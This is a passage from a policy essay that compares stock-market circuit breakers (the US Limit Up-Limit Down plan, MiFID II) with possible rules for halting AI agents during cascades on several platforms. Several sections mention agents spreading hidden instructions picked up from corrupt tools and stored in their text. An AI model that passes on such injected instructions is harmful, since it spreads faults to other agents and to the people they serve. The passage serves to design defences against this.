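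Before May 2010, each US exchange decided for itself how to slow trading in a single share. Market-wide circuit breakers existed, but the crash of 6 May did not trigger them. Mary Schapiro, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called in the heads of the exchanges and of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. They proposed a common rule, which the SEC (2010) approved on 10 June. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every venue had to stop trading it for five minutes. In September, the SEC (2010) extended the rule to the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds.

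These breakers acted only after a price had moved 10%. In April 2011, the exchanges and FINRA proposed a replacement, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which blocks extreme trades before they happen. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012, and it began in April 2013. For the first six months it covered only large companies' shares and some exchange-traded products, according to *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012).

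The SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the plan's current text, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) illustrates it with a large company's share trading at about $25:

1. A central data processor averages the prices at which the share has traded over the past five minutes, on all venues. Here the average is $25.
2. The processor publishes a price band around that average. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most others, so this share may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Every venue must have procedures to prevent trades outside the band.
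3. Suppose the price falls until the lowest offer to sell is $23.75. The share enters a "limit state", in which trading within the band may continue.
4. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, the processor calculates a new band and trading carries on.
5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. Traders can still post bids and offers, but no venue may complete a trade.
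6. The listing exchange then tries to reopen the share through its usual reopening procedure. Other venues resume once there is a new price and a new band.

If a technical fault stops the listing exchange from reopening the share, the processor can issue new bands once at least ten minutes have passed since the pause began. This prevents a fault at one exchange from keeping the share closed on all the others.

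A similar rule for AI agents could start with a narrow limit. Platforms would block calls to a suspect price feed and give its operator a short time to fix or withdraw it. They would halt the agents that depended on the feed only if the fault kept spreading.

### Who writes the rule and who gains from it

Seventeen exchanges and FINRA run the plan. SEC rules authorise them to draft it jointly, but amendments take effect only through the SEC's procedures. Each exchange must obey the plan and enforce it on its members, including brokers that run private trading venues. A new exchange joins by signing the plan as it stands, so it cannot attract traders by promising never to pause trading.

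No law authorises AI platforms to write halting rules together, and they have no self-regulatory body with powers over its members. The SEC could act within five weeks of the 2010 flash crash because it already supervised the stock exchanges. A government that waited for a major cascade before regulating AI platforms would first have to decide which companies counted as platforms.

Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Each of the 18 participants in the exchange plan has one vote, so a company that owns several exchanges gets several votes. Exchanges carrying the NYSE, Cboe and Nasdaq names hold 12 of the 18 votes. That majority is enough to decide how the plan operates, and it is exactly the two thirds needed to propose an amendment to the SEC over other participants' objections. Brokers and investors can advise but not vote.

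In 2019, trade associations for investment funds and brokers joined the exchange IEX in asking for outsiders on the operating committee. They argued that this would make such committees better informed and less prone to conflicts of interest. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) treated the request as outside its scope. A halting rule for AI platforms should give small platforms and business customers votes from the start. Adding them later would require either the consent of companies that benefit from their absence or a regulator willing to overrule those companies.

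### Needless halts and untested thresholds

The 15-second wait prevents many needless pauses. In 2025, shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, but trading paused only 10,763 times, about 11% as often. That is still an average of 43 pauses per trading day. These figures don't show how many of the pauses were useful, because nobody can observe what the price would have done without a pause.

Sometimes the rule itself caused limit states and pauses. The plan originally doubled the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes of trading and narrowed them at 9:45 a.m. Offers that had been inside the wide band could then fall outside the narrow one. More than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed, according to a brokers' association that the SEC cites. The exchanges proposed using narrow bands from the opening, although their own analysis of past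 trading implied that limit states and pauses at the opening could quadruple. They expected traders to adapt by posting offers closer to the market price. The SEC accepted the proposal but asked for evidence afterwards, because nobody could measure how traders would adapt until the new rule took effect.

The plan's arrangements for reopening trading also proved inadequate on 24 August 2015, a day of extreme price swings. The exchanges later changed them to make reopening prices more accurate and so avoid repeated pauses. Other venues now had to wait for the listing exchange's auction, which brought buyers and sellers together in one place. AI platforms face a comparable danger if they restart agents while the hidden instruction is still in the agents' stored text.

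Studies of the plan's overall effect have found encouraging but mixed results. SEC economists found that, by some measures, the plan reduced brief, extreme price swings more than the single-stock breakers had. Another analysis found that pauses and cancelled trades increased for smaller companies' shares. The SEC suggested that faulty starting prices, which an amendment later corrected, might explain this increase. Both studies compared periods in which other market conditions also differed. They are stronger evidence that regulators can repair a common trigger than that a common trigger works better than separate ones.

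Regulators of AI agents would start with much less information. No one has recorded enough cascades to say how many corrupt tool responses signal real danger, and a bad threshold would apply to every platform. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) shows a cautious way to begin. It extends price bands to overnight trading on exchanges, which was due to start on 6 December 2026. For most shares, the bands are set at 20% in each direction, a width the exchanges took from private venues that already traded at night. A share that reaches a band is not paused automatically, but its listing exchange may halt it for the rest of the night. The exchanges will collect data and then propose permanent rules.

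An AI regulator could begin even more gently by requiring platforms to record when a proposed trigger would have tripped, without stopping any agents. The regulator could then identify triggers that trip constantly in normal use, but not whether customers would rush to submit work as a real halt approached.

### The European duty to be able to halt

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, requires every trading venue to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply, but largely lets venues set the thresholds. As Guillaumie and colleagues explain, the duty covers price movements "on that market or a related market", so a venue must be able to respond to price movements that begin elsewhere. Venues must also be able to reject orders that exceed preset limits on price or volume.

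The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has gradually added guidance on how to choose thresholds. Its 2025 draft standards would have venues set them by a method that considers how easily an instrument trades and how much its price normally moves. Venues would base later changes on statistical evidence where possible, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025). PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reports that the drafts also contain clearer rules on disclosing the settings.

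| | US Limit Up-Limit Down plan | EU's MiFID II |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Apply the same band and the same pause | Be able to halt or constrain trading |
| Who chooses the threshold | The exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | Each venue, within EU guidance |
| When a share's main exchange pauses it for volatility | All other venues stop trading it | Other venues may continue |
| Information required | Prices from all venues, combined in one feed | The venue's own prices, and those of related markets |
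| Cost of a bad threshold | Every venue halts needlessly or too late | Mostly limited to one venue |

As adopted in 2014, MiFID II also required a venue important to trading in an instrument to notify regulators when it halted trading, so that they could decide whether other venues should halt too. Regulators could use this power in a long suspension, but it would be of little use during a typical German pause, which ended within two and a half minutes.

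Letting venues choose their own thresholds can work. Guillaumie and colleagues found that prices moved significantly less after European circuit breakers tripped, and that the pauses did not stop prices from reflecting new information, though trading became more expensive. Their data come from 2016, before MiFID II took effect, so they show the effect of venues' own breakers, not of the directive. Trading also largely stopped on other venues during the pauses, an advantage that AI platforms would mostly lack.

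Far more exchanges have circuit breakers than coordinate them. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues surveyed 44 trading venues worldwide in 2016 for *Circuit Breakers*, and 38 had some form of breaker. Of the 29 that answered a question about coordination, 20 favoured it, but only 32% of the exchanges with breakers coordinated them with other venues. Free riding could explain the gap, but so could the expense of connecting different systems. Either way, a rule requiring every platform to have a breaker would probably not be enough to make platforms coordinate them.

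Imposing the same duty on every platform would still be a sensible first step for AI. The law could require each platform to be able to identify every agent that had called a given tool and stop those agents within minutes. Regulators could test this in a drill without knowing the right threshold for a halt. However, platforms would still decide whether to halt, and they would still have an incentive to keep running.

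A common trigger would remove that choice, but it needs a measurement that every platform shares. Exchanges have one, since all venues report the prices of their trades to a central processor. A regulator would have to create the equivalent for agents, perhaps by requiring platforms to report corrupt tools in a standard format. The registry that lists a tool could then take the role of the listing exchange. It would announce when the tool was unsafe and when it was safe again, and every platform would have to block the tool in between. The registry's operator would need strict duties too, because an error or a break-in could block a working tool on every platform.

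### What AI law requires now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering a cascade. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these risks partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

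The Commission could use these powers to improve damping. If an evaluation showed that a model readily passed on hidden instructions, the Commission could ask for better monitoring or for a way to stop affected agents quickly. But the Act sets no threshold at which several platforms must halt, and its procedures are too slow for a fault that spreads in minutes. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, for example, gives providers up to two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

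The powers also apply to one provider at a time. If the Commission restricted only platform A's model, A's customers could move to B, which is the leakage that a mandate should prevent. Withdrawing a model from sale is also closer to pacing than to damping, since it controls which models are available rather than how agents behave during an emergency. The powers may not reach a company that runs agents on another company's model, because that company may not be the model's provider.

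Other parts of the Act apply to AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure. People overseeing these systems must have a stop button or something similar. Organisations must suspend their use of such a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties would apply to some deployed agents, but each organisation would judge the danger for itself. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

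US law requires less, and no general federal rule makes AI platforms slow or stop customers' agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. These reports could help regulators choose a trigger for future halts, but they would arrive long after most cascades had ended.

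Financial regulation already damps AI agents that trade shares. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes, and price bands apply whether a person or an agent placed the order. The rules protect markets from a faulty agent, but they do not stop that agent from passing its fault to other agents. Neither the EU nor the United States requires AI platforms to damp together.

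### Work that moves beyond the law's reach

A mandate stops leakage only among the companies it covers. In the four-platform example, a halt by all four would bring society no net benefit if 60% of the halted work moved to foreign platforms or downloaded models and kept spreading the fault. The break-even point is the same when one platform halts alone. If a halt works only when every platform joins, one foreign platform that kept running could defeat it.

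US regulators could make every venue pause trading because they had authority over all the places where the shares traded. AI agents, however, can do much of their work from anywhere. A government could extend its reach by applying its rule to any platform that serves customers in its territory, as the AI Act does with models on the EU market. A foreign platform would then have to halt the agents it runs for those customers when the rule requires it, or stop serving them. It could still run agents for people elsewhere, and those agents might send messages across the border.

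Downloadable models are harder to regulate. The law could require a company that runs one on its own machines to stop its agents, but a regulator could not check thousands of private computers during a cascade. The regulator would do better to make registries withdraw the corrupt tool.

Leakage weakens the case for a national mandate but does not defeat it. Customers have fewer places to send their work when all the main platforms halt than when only one does. They are also unlikely to set up private hardware just to avoid a few short interruptions a year, though frequent needless halts would make it worthwhile.

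### Charging for activity that adds to the risk

A government could charge platforms for the harm their activity does to others, rather than order them to halt. He et al. treat pricing as a way to manage congestion. The government could also charge for activity that makes cascades more likely, such as calling tools that their publishers have not signed.

In the original four-platform example, where the platforms bear all the damage, each platform that keeps running costs the other three a total of 15. Running is worth at most 12 more than halting, so a charge of 15 would make all four halt. Unlike a mandate, the charge would let exceptionally valuable work continue. If one platform runs hospital agents and halting them would cost 30 instead of 8, a mandate would stop them to prevent 20 in damage, a net loss to society of 10. Under the charge, the platform would pay 15 and keep them running.

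To get such cases right, however, the regulator would need to know more than the damage. A platform that runs while three others halt also takes 9 in later business from them, which benefits the platform but not society. A charge of 15 is therefore too low for some platforms. A platform that would lose 15 in service by halting would pay the charge and keep running, even though halting would save society 20. The charge would have to be 24 to correct for both the damage and the business taken from other platforms, and the regulator would have to estimate customer losses that nobody has yet measured.

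A regulator that mandates damping needs to know when a disturbance is dangerous, which agents can spread it, when it is over, and which services are too important to stop. It does not need to put a price on the harm. Neither mandating damping nor pricing the harm is easier in every case, and the choice depends partly on how quickly the harm grows if the regulator makes a mistake.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in 1974. Let $k$ be how fast the cost of each extra unit of damping rises, $d$ how fast its benefit falls, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. If both change at a steady rate, the expected advantage of a charge over a fixed requirement is

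$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2k^2}(k-d).$$

A charge is therefore better when $k$ is larger than $d$, and a fixed requirement is better when $d$ is larger. For ordinary congestion, $k$ is often larger. If the charge is slightly too low, agents respond a little more slowly, and the regulator can raise it next month. A cascade may have a tipping point beyond which it spreads by itself. Slightly too little damping could then be disastrous, so a fixed requirement is safer.

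Charges would also act too slowly in an emergency. An agent stuck in a loop does not respond to a higher price unless its owner has set a spending limit, and a customer on a flat monthly fee may never see the increase. A permanent charge would encourage customers to use foreign platforms or downloaded models every day, whereas a halt would do so only when it happens. Rich companies could pay to keep their agents running, which might favour incumbents as much as expensive monitoring rules would.

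Regulators could use charges to discourage risky activity in normal times and impose a mandatory halt when a fault begins to spread. They could also let platforms pay to exempt a limited amount of urgent work from the halt, such as the work done by the hospital's agents. The limit would have to be strict, because every exempted agent could still spread the fault.
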